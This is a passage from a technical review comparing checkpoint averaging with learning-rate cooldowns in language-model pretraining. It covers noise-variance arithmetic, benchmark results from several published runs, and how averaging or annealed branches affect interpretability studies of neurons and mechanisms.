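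The table also shows that a sparse average of ten checkpoints can cut the variance to a tenth at best, while a dense average over the same stretch cuts it to a fiftieth in the steep direction. In the flat direction, the number of checkpoints hardly matters, and only a longer stretch of training helps. Each extra checkpoint brings a smaller gain than the last. When Tian and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a fixed stretch of 80 billion tokens, the score was 62.8 with two checkpoints, 63.4 with four, 63.8 with eight and 63.6 with sixteen. The length of the stretch mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it.

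An EMA built from widely spaced checkpoints can effectively average only a few models. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes language models that generate text by gradually transforming noise, trained without decaying the learning rate. The released code rebuilds an EMA from states saved every 20 billion tokens, and for the final three-billion-parameter model its half-life was 1% of the training so far. At two trillion tokens, that half-life equals one interval, so the last state would get half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If the states' errors are unrelated, this reduces them about as much as averaging three states equally. The EMA still lowered the cross-entropy on held-out text from 1.006 to 0.968.

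### The gradients a cooldown would have seen

The identity is exact because it only rearranges a sum, but a real cooldown would not necessarily have ended at the average. Each smaller step in a cooldown leads to different weights, and so to a different next gradient, while the average reuses updates computed at the noisy weights of the high-learning-rate run.

The difference appears even without noise. Suppose a weight starts at 1 and each step at the full learning rate halves its distance from the best value, 0. The five checkpoints are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and their equal-weight average is 0.39. A linear cooldown from the same start takes four steps at 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of the full learning rate and ends at 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.30. It ends closer to 0 than the average because its smaller early steps leave larger gradients for the later ones.

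With noise, the error can go the other way. In the table above, the mean of 1,000 steps leaves a variance of 0.001 in the steep direction, while the linear cooldown it imitates leaves 0.004. A low learning rate weakens both the random kicks and the pull towards the minimum, so the effect of a cooldown's last kicks fades slowly. The mean and the cooldown agree in the flat direction, where the gradient hardly changes during the window.

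*Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier version of the equivalence and states the assumption it needs, that the gradient for a given batch stays about the same throughout the window. In a test on an image classifier, the length of such a gradient changed by less than 5% over 1,000 steps, and its cosine with the original mostly stayed above 0.5. A cosine above 0.5 still allows the direction to turn by up to 60 degrees, so the gradient was constant only in a loose sense.

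Sandler and colleagues also compared averages with branches trained on the matching schedules. The average of two checkpoints, for example, corresponds to training at half the learning rate between them. The losses matched closely, but the weights differed. The difference was much smaller than between two branches trained on different batches. An average can therefore be a good substitute for a cooldown in terms of loss without having the same weights, and a study of individual neurons depends on the weights.

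An average of weights can also converge to a point away from the minimum. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a loss that is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. Noise shifts the weight's average position to the gentler side, and a longer EMA only estimates that position more precisely. Lowering the learning rate moves the average position towards the minimum.

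They then ran five cooldown branches on an image generator with 675 million parameters. Adding an EMA improved all five, and in four of them the cooldown with an EMA beat an EMA of the constant-rate run. This suggests that lowering the rate and averaging have partly different effects. Tian and colleagues, however, found no gain from combining them in a language model, either by averaging checkpoints from within a cooldown or by starting a cooldown from an average.

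The two language models did differ in their geometry. In Tian and colleagues' measurements, the cooldown quickly lowered the entropy of the singular values of the feed-forward weight matrices, which corresponds to a lower effective rank. It also sharply raised the matrices' condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. The averages showed neither change to the same extent. Measuring effective rank on an averaged model would therefore give a cleaner view of the constant-rate model but a poor prediction of the annealed model's effective rank.

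### Quadratic-accurate merging

*QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that is meant to correct for the gradients that a cooldown would have computed. It starts from the same desired cooldown w(1) to w(k) but derives different averaging weights. The weight of checkpoint j is the probability of accepting exactly j updates if each update i were accepted independently with probability w(i).

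For the linear cooldown with five checkpoints, the weights are 3.8%, 24.6%, 43.0%, 24.6% and 3.8%. In the halving example, the weighted average is 0.30, exactly what the real cooldown reached. Wang and colleagues prove that the two match for noiseless gradient descent on any quadratic loss, and that no other set of weights that depends only on the cooldown's shape has this property.

The correction makes averaging less effective at reducing noise, which the noiseless theory doesn't account for. If the checkpoints have unrelated errors, equal weights cut the variance to 20% of its original value, but these bell-shaped weights cut it only to 31%. With 40 checkpoints, about 95% of the weight falls on the middle ten.

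Wang and colleagues also prove that saved checkpoints don't contain enough information to reconstruct a cooldown exactly. They construct two smooth, bowl-shaped losses on which ordinary gradient descent visits the same points, with the same gradients and loss values. But a cooldown ends at a different point on each loss, because it visits points that the original run never reached. No method of combining the checkpoints can therefore reproduce both cooldowns. For a small step size η, the unavoidable error is proportional to η³, and quadratic-accurate merging achieves this rate. The proof covers a fixed number of noiseless steps, whereas real checkpoints are thousands of noisy Adam steps apart, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the error for a language model.

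The method did best with long windows. Wang and colleagues applied it to constant-rate checkpoints of SmolLM3 and of OpenEuroLLM-Prelude, a model with nine billion parameters. With windows of about 0.4 trillion tokens, it scored lower than Tian and colleagues' weights in 21 of 36 comparisons, mostly by small amounts. With windows of about 1.5 trillion tokens, it scored higher in 29 of 36. The largest gains were in mathematics, at 9 to 11 points for SmolLM3 and 33 to 36 points for Prelude, where Tian and colleagues' weights produced a model that no longer generated text properly.

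The bell-shaped weights combine models from a shorter stretch of training, which is a more likely reason for these gains than the better match to a cooldown. Another set of weights with the same centre and spread, but without the exact match on quadratics, scored slightly higher on the same mathematics test, by 0.3 points for SmolLM3 and 0.7 for Prelude. Wang and colleagues had no cooldown runs to compare with, so it is unknown whether their averages come closer to an annealed model.

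### Blending mechanisms that change

Prelude's failure is an extreme case of a general problem. Averaging checkpoints smooths out every difference between them, including what the model learned in the meantime. If a mechanism forms suddenly, successive equally weighted averages show it forming gradually, over the full length of the averaging window. Induction heads formed over about 2.5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. Averaging four checkpoints saved 25 billion tokens apart, a typical choice for Tian and colleagues, would spread that change over 100 billion.

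The averaged model can also look like it has a mechanism that the model never had during training. Suppose one neuron performs a function for the first half of the window and another takes over for the second half. Each neuron's contribution is its input weight times its output weight. Both weights are 1 for the active neuron and 0 for the inactive one. In the average, all four weights are 0.5, so each neuron contributes 0.25. The function now seems to be shared between two neurons, and it is half as strong as it was at every checkpoint.

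Damage of this kind was evidently small over the 5 billion tokens between GPT-2's two checkpoints, since the loss was lower halfway between them than at either end. It is a concern over longer stretches. At OpenCoder's batch size, 100 billion tokens are about 24,000 steps, and almost half of the neurons carrying a construct changed over such a gap, even late in training. Averaging over that many steps would reduce the noise in the list of these neurons, but would also merge lists that really were different.

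An average of checkpoints also lags behind the run, by about half the window with equal weights and by about 1/(1 − α) steps for an EMA. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) proposes a correction for this bias in fine-tuning. Someone studying an old run can avoid most of the lag more simply, by averaging checkpoints from both sides of the step of interest. This average includes some later training and still blurs a sudden change, but the midpoint of the change stays in the right place.

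Averages can make training look more orderly than it is. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged groups of eight checkpoints saved 500 steps apart, in models of 124 million to 2 billion parameters. Five successive averages lay almost on a straight line, with more than 94% of their variance in a single direction, while the raw checkpoints were much more scattered. The loss also fell steadily from one average to the next, without the dip that occurs between raw checkpoints.

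Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, and a pure random walk in very many dimensions, averaged in the same way, would have about 96% of its variance in one direction. This weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument that smoothing alone wouldn't produce such a line. They also found that moving further along the line lowered the loss again, which is better evidence of steady progress because it wouldn't be expected if the line came only from the overlap. Researchers can avoid mistaking overlap for gradual change by comparing averages that have no checkpoints in common.

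## Nemotron 3 Super and other runs: how closely averages match annealed models

If averaging checkpoints rescales the updates as a cooldown would, the averaged model should score about as well as an annealed one. In direct tests on language models, it usually comes close, although models with longer cooldowns can do better.

Nvidia used averaged checkpoints to track the training of Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model with 120.6 billion parameters, over 25 trillion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant until 20 trillion tokens and then fell to 1% of its peak. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the benchmark scores of individual checkpoints were noisy during the constant-rate phase. Nvidia therefore saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and averaged those from the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens, using Tian and colleagues' square-root weights. It estimates that measuring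 progress with cooldown branches could have taken about 4 trillion extra tokens, or 16% of the pretraining compute.

At each point in the run, Nvidia reports only the best of the three averages. While the learning rate was constant, that average scored 2 to 4 points higher than the raw checkpoint on the mean of 12 benchmarks.

Picking the best of three averages favours averaging, because there is only one raw checkpoint score to compare it with. If the three averages were equally good and their scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of s points, the best score would be about 0.85s too high. Selection alone could produce a 2-point gap only if s were about 2.4, which is large for a mean of 12 benchmarks. The windows also overlap, so their errors are probably similar, which makes the advantage smaller. Most of the gap is therefore likely to be real.

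The gap narrowed during the decay, and the two curves nearly coincided by the end. Selecting the best of three averages matters more here, because if the best one only equals the annealed checkpoint, a typical average may be slightly worse.

The gain of 2 to 4 points is over raw checkpoints, so it doesn't measure how close the averages came to annealed models. Nvidia tested that on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Averages that imitated a cooldown of about 500 billion tokens beat the real cooldown, but those that imitated 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. That would make sense if a longer window mixes in more outdated weights.

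### Averages against annealed branches

ByteDance ran a similar test in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). Starting from a 13-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at 1.4 trillion tokens, the team trained two branches for another 250 billion tokens, one at the constant learning rate and one with a falling rate. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored well above both branches at first, but were later about level with the annealed branch.

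Comparing the averages with the annealed branch is fair only once the branch has finished annealing, and by then the averages had lost their early lead. Soon after the split, the branch still had a high learning rate and most of its noise, whereas an average already resembles the end of a cooldown.

Averaging can also lower scores early in training. At 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the raw checkpoint, probably because the model was still improving quickly and the averages included older, weaker weights. By the end of training, the spacing mattered much less, and averaging fifteen checkpoints scored nearly one point higher than averaging three. Averaging over such long stretches of training is a problem for research on how mechanisms form, because some mechanisms, such as induction heads, can form long before the model has trained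 on that many tokens.

A smaller model provides actual scores for averages and annealed checkpoints at the same token counts. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, averaged 15 checkpoints of Villanova 2B, spaced 4 billion tokens apart. These are the mean accuracies on a set of multiple-choice tests, in per cent:

| Tokens | Raw, constant rate | Averaged, constant rate | Annealed | Annealed, then averaged |
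|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629 billion | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 1.34 trillion | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| 2.31 trillion | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

The averages achieved all of the gain from annealing at 629 billion tokens, 89% of it at 1.34 trillion and 70% at 2.31 trillion. This decline may not be due to longer training alone, because the cooldowns also differed. The one that ended at 629 billion tokens lowered the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak, while the other two lowered it to a hundredth. Curci and colleagues also switched to higher-quality data during annealing, so some of the remaining gap may come from the data, whose effect an average of earlier checkpoints can't reproduce.

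Models annealed from an average instead of a raw checkpoint scored 53.9 and 53.7, so averaging first made little difference. The cooldown apparently removes most of the noise that affects these scores anyway.

### Long-context training with 25 matched budgets

Benchmark scores are a coarse measure because each answer counts as right or wrong, however confident the model was. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared perplexities instead in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. They studied the stage after ordinary pretraining in which developers train a model on longer texts, here 32,000 tokens at a time.

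They measured two perplexities on government reports, each for a different set of tokens. To choose the tokens, they ran another model, Llama-3.1-8B, once with the full preceding text and once with only a nearby chunk of it:

- **LongPPL** covers tokens that Llama predicted well with the full text but more than 2 nats worse with the chunk. They make up 1.4% of the test text.
- **ShortPPL** covers tokens that Llama also predicted well with the full text, but even better with the chunk. They make up 25%.

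LongPPL therefore comes closer than an overall loss to measuring one particular ability, which is finding and using distant information.

One experiment used a model with 245 million parameters outside its embeddings and combined five amounts of ordinary pretraining with five amounts of long-context training. Each of the 25 configurations had two runs on the same number of tokens, one with a linearly falling learning rate and one with a constant rate. The constant-rate run was scored twice, using its latest checkpoint and an equal-weight average of its last four. The unaveraged checkpoints had higher and more erratic perplexities than the decayed models, while the averages closely matched the decayed models in both respects.

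To quantify the match, Qiao and colleagues used Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. If x stands for the perplexities of the decayed models and y for those of the constant-rate ones, then

concordance = 2 · covariance(x, y) / (variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

Concordance is 1 only if every y equals its x, whereas an ordinary correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if every y is far too high. If x and y both have a standard deviation of 0.3 and every y is 0.3 above its x, the correlation is still 1, but the concordance is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09), or 0.67.

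The concordance coefficient suits this question, but its value depends on how much the configurations vary. If every y were 0.03 too high, the concordance would be 0.995. Among models whose perplexities varied by only 0.03, the same error would lower it to 0.67. Both training budgets in this study vary fivefold, so a high concordance shows that averages track large differences between models, but it is weaker evidence that they would rank two neighbouring checkpoints correctly.

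In a larger model with 1.22 billion total parameters, averaging checkpoints lowered LongPPL from 2.284 to 2.210 and ShortPPL from 2.082 to 2.041, where each figure is a mean over eleven points in training. These are drops of about 0.033 and 0.020 nats per token. Noise therefore seems to hurt the use of distant context more than it hurts ordinary prediction, so a raw checkpoint would understate long-context ability by more. Spacing the four averaged checkpoints up to five times further apart changed LongPPL by at most 0.012.

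The long-context runs were probably less noisy than most constant-rate phases, because ordinary pretraining had already ended with a cooldown and these runs started from a tenth of the peak learning rate. Averaging four checkpoints may not be enough when the rate is at its peak.

### A single run against many cosine runs

*Anytime Pretraining* makes a stricter comparison, testing one long constant-rate run against a series of cosine runs of different lengths, each tuned separately. The models had 150 and 300 million parameters. The shortest runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found best for a given amount of compute. The longest used 32 times as many tokens for the smaller model and 16 times as many for the larger one.

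For both sizes, the EMA of a constant-rate run stayed close to the best cosine loss at nearly every length. The researchers picked that run afterwards from a set with different settings because it stayed close. This shows that such a run exists, but a developer has to choose the settings in advance.

They therefore also picked the best settings at four times the shortest length and followed the same run onwards. From that length on, the smaller model's average was never more than 0.0051 nats worse than the cosine run, and the larger model's average was always better. A gap of 0.005 nats is about a twentieth of the roughly 0.1 nats that a cooldown can remove.

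This seems to conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that averaging achieves only part of what a cooldown does. One explanation is that they kept the averaging window fixed, while here it grew in proportion to the training so far. By the end of the longest run, the half-life was about 16,000 steps, long enough to average out noise in much flatter directions.

Another reason may be that these runs had no weight decay. If their weights grew, as OpenCoder's did, that growth may have had a slight annealing effect, leaving less room for averaging to improve the model. Most language models do use weight decay, and the researchers list its absence as a limitation of their conclusions.

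They also repeated the comparison with batches 16 times as large, which reduces gradient noise. The averaged constant-rate run then generally beat cosine at every length except the shortest. When there is little noise to remove, lowering the learning rate mostly slows learning.

### Tasks where averaging is not enough

The clearest evidence that averaging does not fully match annealing comes from outside language modelling. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a standard set for comparing training methods, including image classification, translation, speech recognition and predicting clicks on advertisements. On six of them, averaging without lowering the learning rate gave a worse final result than annealing, even after heavy tuning of the averages. The exception was reconstructing medical scans, where results varied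 a lot between runs.

On two of the tasks, the averaged model reached the benchmark's target score at a constant learning rate, but it needed more steps than an annealed model. So on these tasks too, averaging at a constant rate provides only part of the benefit of annealing.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to averaging, because Ajroldi and colleagues generally kept the learning rate that had worked best with a schedule. That rate could be too high for a run that never lowers it. In *Anytime Pretraining*, the best constant rate for long runs was a third of the best rate for short runs. A lower constant rate might have narrowed the gap on AlgoPerf, though it also slows progress.

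The AlgoPerf tasks also differ from language-model pretraining. Many of the AlgoPerf models pass over the same data repeatedly, while language models usually see most of their text once. For language models, I would put more weight on the tests from ByteDance, Villanova and the long-context study, but the AlgoPerf results are a good reason to check whether an average matches a cooldown.

### Averaging after annealing

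If averaging and annealing remove the same noise, averaging an annealed model's last checkpoints should gain little. In Villanova 2B, this averaging added 0.1 to 0.5 points, depending on the weights and the stage of training, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 points when the learning rate was constant. Ajroldi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a speech recognition model, where averaging helped a lot while the learning rate stayed constant but hardly at all once it had fallen to zero.

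Curci and colleagues attribute this to the checkpoints becoming more alike. During Villanova's constant-rate phase, the distance between the weights of checkpoints about 8 billion tokens apart stayed roughly the same, and during the decay it shrank towards zero. The distance correlated with the gain from averaging at 0.925, but both fall with the learning rate, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

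They also averaged public checkpoints of other models, with results that matter to anyone who works with them:

| Model and stage | Score of the raw checkpoint | Change with 5 checkpoints | With 10 | With 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 8.1 trillion tokens, constant rate | 58.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| SmolLM3, 11.1 trillion tokens, after decay | 60.2 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, 1.2 trillion tokens, rate still high | 71.2 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
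| OLMo 3 7B, 5.9 trillion tokens, after decay | 73.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The SmolLM3 checkpoints are 94.4 billion tokens apart, so fifteen of them span more than a trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, using a window that long removed nearly all the benefit of averaging. After the decay, it made the model worse, presumably because it mixed the annealed weights with noisier ones from before the decay. When checkpoints are this far apart, averaging fewer of them is safer.

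Some developers still average checkpoints at the end of training. Nvidia's final base model was an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens, even though the run had a full cooldown. Further annealing can also bring little benefit. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, lowered the learning rate of their 30-billion-parameter model to 1% of its peak and kept it there for 1.6 trillion tokens. They then lowered it to zero over another 0.3 trillion tokens, but discarded the resulting model because it showed no clear improvement on benchmarks.

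### Equal scores and different mechanisms

All these tests compare losses or task scores, which two models can share while working differently inside. Models with equal scores can also get different questions right. If two models each answer 53.7% of the questions correctly, they could both be right on as few as 7.4% of them. The correct answers of an average and an annealed branch from the same run would surely overlap far more, but the scores don't show how much.

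The cosine runs in *Anytime Pretraining* had nearly the same loss as the averaged constant-rate run, but each was trained separately with its own learning-rate schedule. There is no reason to expect a given function to use the same neurons in all of them. An average and an annealed model from the same run have more in common, but their geometry still differed in the studies by Tian's and Catalan-Tatjer's groups.

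LongPPL is a little more informative than a general score, because a model must be able to retrieve distant information to do well on it. But two models could retrieve that information with different attention heads.

A direct test would compare three models that start from the same checkpoint: an average of later constant-rate checkpoints and two annealed branches trained on the same text in different orders. Wilam's method from the OpenCoder study could identify the neurons that carry each function in all three. If the average shared as many of these neurons with either branch as the branches shared with each other, it would be as good a substitute for an annealed model as a second cooldown. Sharing fewer would mean that the average differs from the annealed models in a way that their equal scores don't show.

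A researcher could test linear probes on the same three models by fitting a probe to one annealed branch and applying it, without refitting, to the other branch and to the average.

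## A 1B OLMo-2 run: annealing a branch from every checkpoint

Averaging takes less compute than annealing, but running a cooldown from a checkpoint is the direct way to find out what it would have done. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran cooldowns from fourteen points along a single run. They were studying how the length of pretraining affects a model's later gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. Most of the study uses small chess-playing models, and this run was their test on text.

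The model has OLMo 2's architecture and 1.48 billion parameters. It trained on 200 billion tokens, largely mathematical web text, at a constant learning rate of 0.0004. Shen and colleagues started a branch from each of fourteen checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 5 billion tokens. Each annealed model then had one pass of fine-tuning on worked maths solutions and up to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss ended up more accurate, and models with longer pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

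### What the branches made comparable

Shen and colleagues wanted the number of pretraining tokens to be the only difference between their starting points. The raw checkpoints already had the same learning rate, so it isn't obvious why annealing them was necessary.

One reason is that fine-tuning also anneals a model. The fine-tuning here used a learning rate of at most 0.00001, a fortieth of the pretraining rate. A raw checkpoint would have lost some of its noise during fine-tuning, and the improvement would have looked like a gain from the worked solutions.

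The schedule can also matter more after fine-tuning than before it. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, compared models trained on a complete schedule with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion tokens. They fine-tuned all of them on the same 100,000 examples:

| Tokens | Schedule | Multiple-choice accuracy before fine-tuning | Easiest maths problems solved in 16 tries, after fine-tuning |
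|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | complete | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion | interrupted | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion | complete | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion | interrupted | 49.1% | 9.4% |

A gap of 0.3 points before fine-tuning grew to 6 to 9 points afterward. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the missing learning-rate decay and to differences in data repetition, so the decay may explain only part of it. Yano and colleagues, in contrast, found that models that had never been annealed did slightly better after fine-tuning. Since the schedule can change the result, there is good reason to anneal every starting point in the same way.

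Annealing can also remove differences that come only from the learning rate. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that runs with different peak rates reached equivalent training loss once the rate had fallen to zero over 50 or 100 billion tokens. Higher peak rates made annealing more effective, but this only offset the worse results they had produced in the earlier stage.

Shen and colleagues may not have needed the branches for their main result. If noise had added the same amount to every checkpoint's loss, it would not have changed their ranking. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) tested a similar question by ranking runs with different warmup lengths before and after 5,000 steps of decay. The order mostly held, although at higher peak learning rates the decay sometimes favoured a longer warmup. Shen and colleagues report no fine-tuning from the raw checkpoints,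 so their study doesn't show what the branches changed.

### What the branches cost

A branch of 5 billion tokens is 2.5% of the 200-billion-token main run. All fourteen add up to 70 billion tokens, or 35%.

The alternative is a separate run for each length, as Shen and colleagues did for the chess models. Fourteen separate runs, with lengths evenly spaced from 10 to 200 billion tokens, would need about 1.47 trillion tokens, more than five times the 270 billion for the main run and its branches together. Branching saves less with fewer lengths. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* estimates that Hoffmann's group could have used 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³, assuming four lengths per model and cooldowns of 10%.

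Whether 35% is a lot depends on what the study does next. At full length, reinforcement learning from one checkpoint involves up to 12.6 billion tokens. By Shen and colleagues' formula, that takes as much compute as pretraining on about 17 billion tokens, over three times as many as the branch uses. In a study that only inspects neurons, the branches could easily take more compute than anything else.

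For a larger model, a few branches may be enough. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes annealing an 8-billion-parameter model in three branches, which ended at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each branch lasted 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens. Training continued from the last branch, so only the first two were extra, and they added training equal to 6.7% of that phase.

### How long a branch should be

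In the noisy quadratic, each step multiplies the old displacement by 1 − ηh. During a linear cooldown of T steps, the learning rates add up to ηT/2, so the share of the old displacement that remains at the end is about

exp(−hηT/2)

For h = 0.01, η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, this is 0.61. The branch also adds new noise of its own. With a gradient-noise variance of 1, as before, the totals are:

| Length of the branch | Old displacement left, flat direction (h = 0.01) | Variance, flat direction | Variance, steep direction (h = 1) |
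|---|---|---|---|
| No branch | 100% | 5.0 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 steps | 61% | 3.7 | 0.004 |
| 3,000 steps | 22% | 2.5 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.7% | 1.4 | 0.001 |
| 30,000 steps | almost none | 0.8 | 0.001 |

In a short branch, the weights settle along the steep directions, which account for most of the drop in loss, but not along the flat ones. Even after the old displacement has gone, a branch must be four times as long to halve the remaining variance. A loss curve that has levelled off is therefore weak evidence that the weights have settled.

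A researcher can also use the formula to choose a branch's length. A linear cooldown of T steps erases as much of the old displacement as T/2 steps at the constant rate. The researcher can measure how long a quantity's fluctuations last in the main run, then make the branch several times longer. In OpenCoder, neurons that dropped off a construct's list and later returned were typically absent for 10,000 steps. The OLMo-2 branches lasted about 2,400 steps, equivalent to 1,200 at the constant rate. If the neurons in the two models behave alike, most such absences would persist through these branches.

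Experiments on cooldown length have mostly measured loss. In 2024, Hägele and colleagues varied the length in a 124-million-parameter model. Loss fell below that of a cosine schedule once the cooldown took up somewhere between 10% and 20% of training, and longer cooldowns lowered it little further. But in a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, or 5%, almost exactly matched cosine. They concluded that the cooldown can be a smaller share of a long run if it has enough steps. In their one-billion-parameter model, lengthening the cooldown from 5% to 20% didn't necessarily improve benchmark scores.

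More recent results differ on how long the decay should be. In the LLM-jp-4 team's trials, performance kept improving with longer decays across the range they tested. *IMU-1* (2026) compared cooldowns of 10%, 20% and 30% in a small model and found that 20% matched cosine, while the other two did worse. But the final training loss was higher with the 10% cooldown (3.234) than with no cooldown (3.188). This is hard to explain except by measurement noise, so the comparison is weak evidence for 20%.

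Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why the best share shrinks. They write the excess loss, up to constant factors, as

S(t) + sum over past steps j of K(t − t(j)) · η(j)²

where t is the sum of all learning rates so far. S is what the model has yet to learn. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and K is the share of that noise that remains. In one direction of the noisy quadratic K would fall exponentially, but over many directions of ever smaller curvature it falls as a power of t. There is then no length at which all the noise has gone.

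For hard tasks, which the model learns slowly, the best share of the run to use for decay falls as the run gets longer, but the best number of decay steps still rises. With illustrative values for the two exponents (q = 2 and s = 0.2), a run twenty times as long should use about half the share for decay, which is eleven times as many steps. The theory covers a simpler kind of model trained with plain SGD, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size.

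Shen and colleagues annealed every checkpoint on the same 5 billion tokens, so the cooldown makes up a third of the total training for the earliest annealed model but only about 2.4% for the latest. Hu and colleagues had found 2.5% too short for MiniCPM. If the late branches were too short here as well, the later models look worse than they should, and the benefit of longer pretraining is larger than reported. However, Rofin and colleagues found that less annealed models forget less in fine-tuning, which could help the later models. A second set of branches, with each cooldown a fixed share of the training so far, would show whether the shrinking share affects the results.

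### What else changes in a branch

A branch trains on extra text, so a mechanism that forms during the branch will be in the annealed model but not in the checkpoint. For example, a 5-billion-token branch from a checkpoint at 1 billion tokens would run past the whole period when Olsson's group saw induction heads form, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the heads were already in the checkpoint. From a checkpoint at 100 billion tokens, a branch of the same length adds only 5% to the training.

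Many developers also change the data at this point. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose learning rate fell during cooldown while the data mix changed and the context length rose from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. The paper acknowledges that the drop in loss can't be divided among the three changes. OpenCoder's data and the settings of Steerling's concept heads also changed during cooldown, so their effects are similarly hard to separate from that of the learning rate.

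The OLMo-2 run may share this problem, because the descriptions of its data conflict. The main text gives the pretraining mix as 70% mathematical web text and 30% Dolma 3, a general collection, and says the branches used Dolma 3. But an appendix table lists the same corpus for the branches as for the main run. If the main text is right, annealing dropped the mathematical web text. All fourteen branches would have had the same change, so comparing them with each other is still reasonable, but comparing a branch with its raw checkpoint would mix the effect of the learning rate with that of the data.

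The optimizer's state can change too, since public checkpoints often contain only the weights, without the running averages that Adam uses to scale its steps. *KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training data, started five cooldowns from one public OLMo 3 checkpoint, each with a fresh optimizer and a 58-step warmup. Resetting the optimizer probably has a minor effect, because with the settings in the OLMo-2 run, Adam's average of squared gradients covers only about 20 steps.

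Finally, the model keeps learning while the learning rate falls, and the curvature around its weights may rise. A branch as short as the one Rofin and colleagues ran from SmolLM3 may not reproduce this rise.

### Separating the effects

To isolate the effect of the learning rate, the branch needs a control that trains on the same text at the constant rate. If the branch uses the main run's next batches, the main run can serve as the control without extra training, provided that it has a checkpoint at the step where the branch ends.

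A fuller design adds a few more branches:

| Compare | With | To measure |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-billion-token cooldown on the main run's text | The main run after the same text | The effect of lowering the rate |
| The same cooldown | A second one with the text in another order | Noise that remains after annealing |
| The same cooldown | One of 20 billion tokens that ends at the same token count | Noise that needs longer to settle |
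| The same cooldown | One on the release data | The effect of the data while the rate falls |
| The main run | A constant-rate branch on the release data | The effect of the data at a constant rate |

The longer cooldown has to start 15 billion tokens earlier, so that both models have seen the same amount of text. The five branches add up to 40 billion tokens, or 20% of the OLMo-2 main run. Few projects have the compute for that at every checkpoint, but doing it at one or two would be enough to find out whether a single branch is safe to rely on at the others.

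Other studies have used parts of this design. KletterMix ran five cooldowns that differed only in their share of German text, which isolates the effect of the data but not that of the learning rate. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compared models that switched to specialised data with a control that stayed on ordinary web text for the same number of tokens, with all other settings identical.

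The annealed branch and the constant-rate control don't make the same progress, however, even when they train on the same text. In both the river-valley picture and Li and colleagues' formula, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, and a linear cooldown has half the sum of a constant-rate run of the same length. A second control checkpoint is therefore worth saving from the main run, halfway through the branch's tokens. If a feature is present in the annealed model and at the end of the constant-rate control, but not at the halfway point, the lower rate probably slowed its formation. If it appears only in the annealed model, noise may have hidden it in both controls, or the lower rate may have allowed it to form.

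Comparing two cooldowns with different data orders gives an estimate of the leftover noise. If a neuron's score differs by d between them, d²/2 estimates the variance of each score. This estimate is very rough for a single neuron, and averaging over many neurons improves it. A difference between the raw checkpoint and a branch should be attributed to annealing only if it is large compared with this noise.

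But the two branches start from the same weights, so comparing them misses part of the noise. In the flat direction above, a cooldown of 1,000 steps leaves a variance of 3.7. About half of that comes from the old displacement, which both branches inherit, so their disagreement would reveal only the other half. Agreement between two short branches is therefore weak evidence that a list of neurons is free of noise. After 10,000 steps, the inherited part is negligible.

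Extra branches help measure noise, but they aren't the best way to get a low loss. Dremov and colleagues ran four cooldowns on separate portions of data and averaged the final weights. The average beat the individual models, but a single longer run on all of that data beat every average they tried.

### What the annealed model represents

An annealed branch is the best guide to what the run would have produced if the developer had stopped at step t. The result depends on the length, shape and data of the cooldown, so a report on an annealed checkpoint should state all three. When only the loss matters, a constant correction like the 2.45% that von Rütte and colleagues measured may be enough, but no one has shown that such a correction exists for neurons or features.

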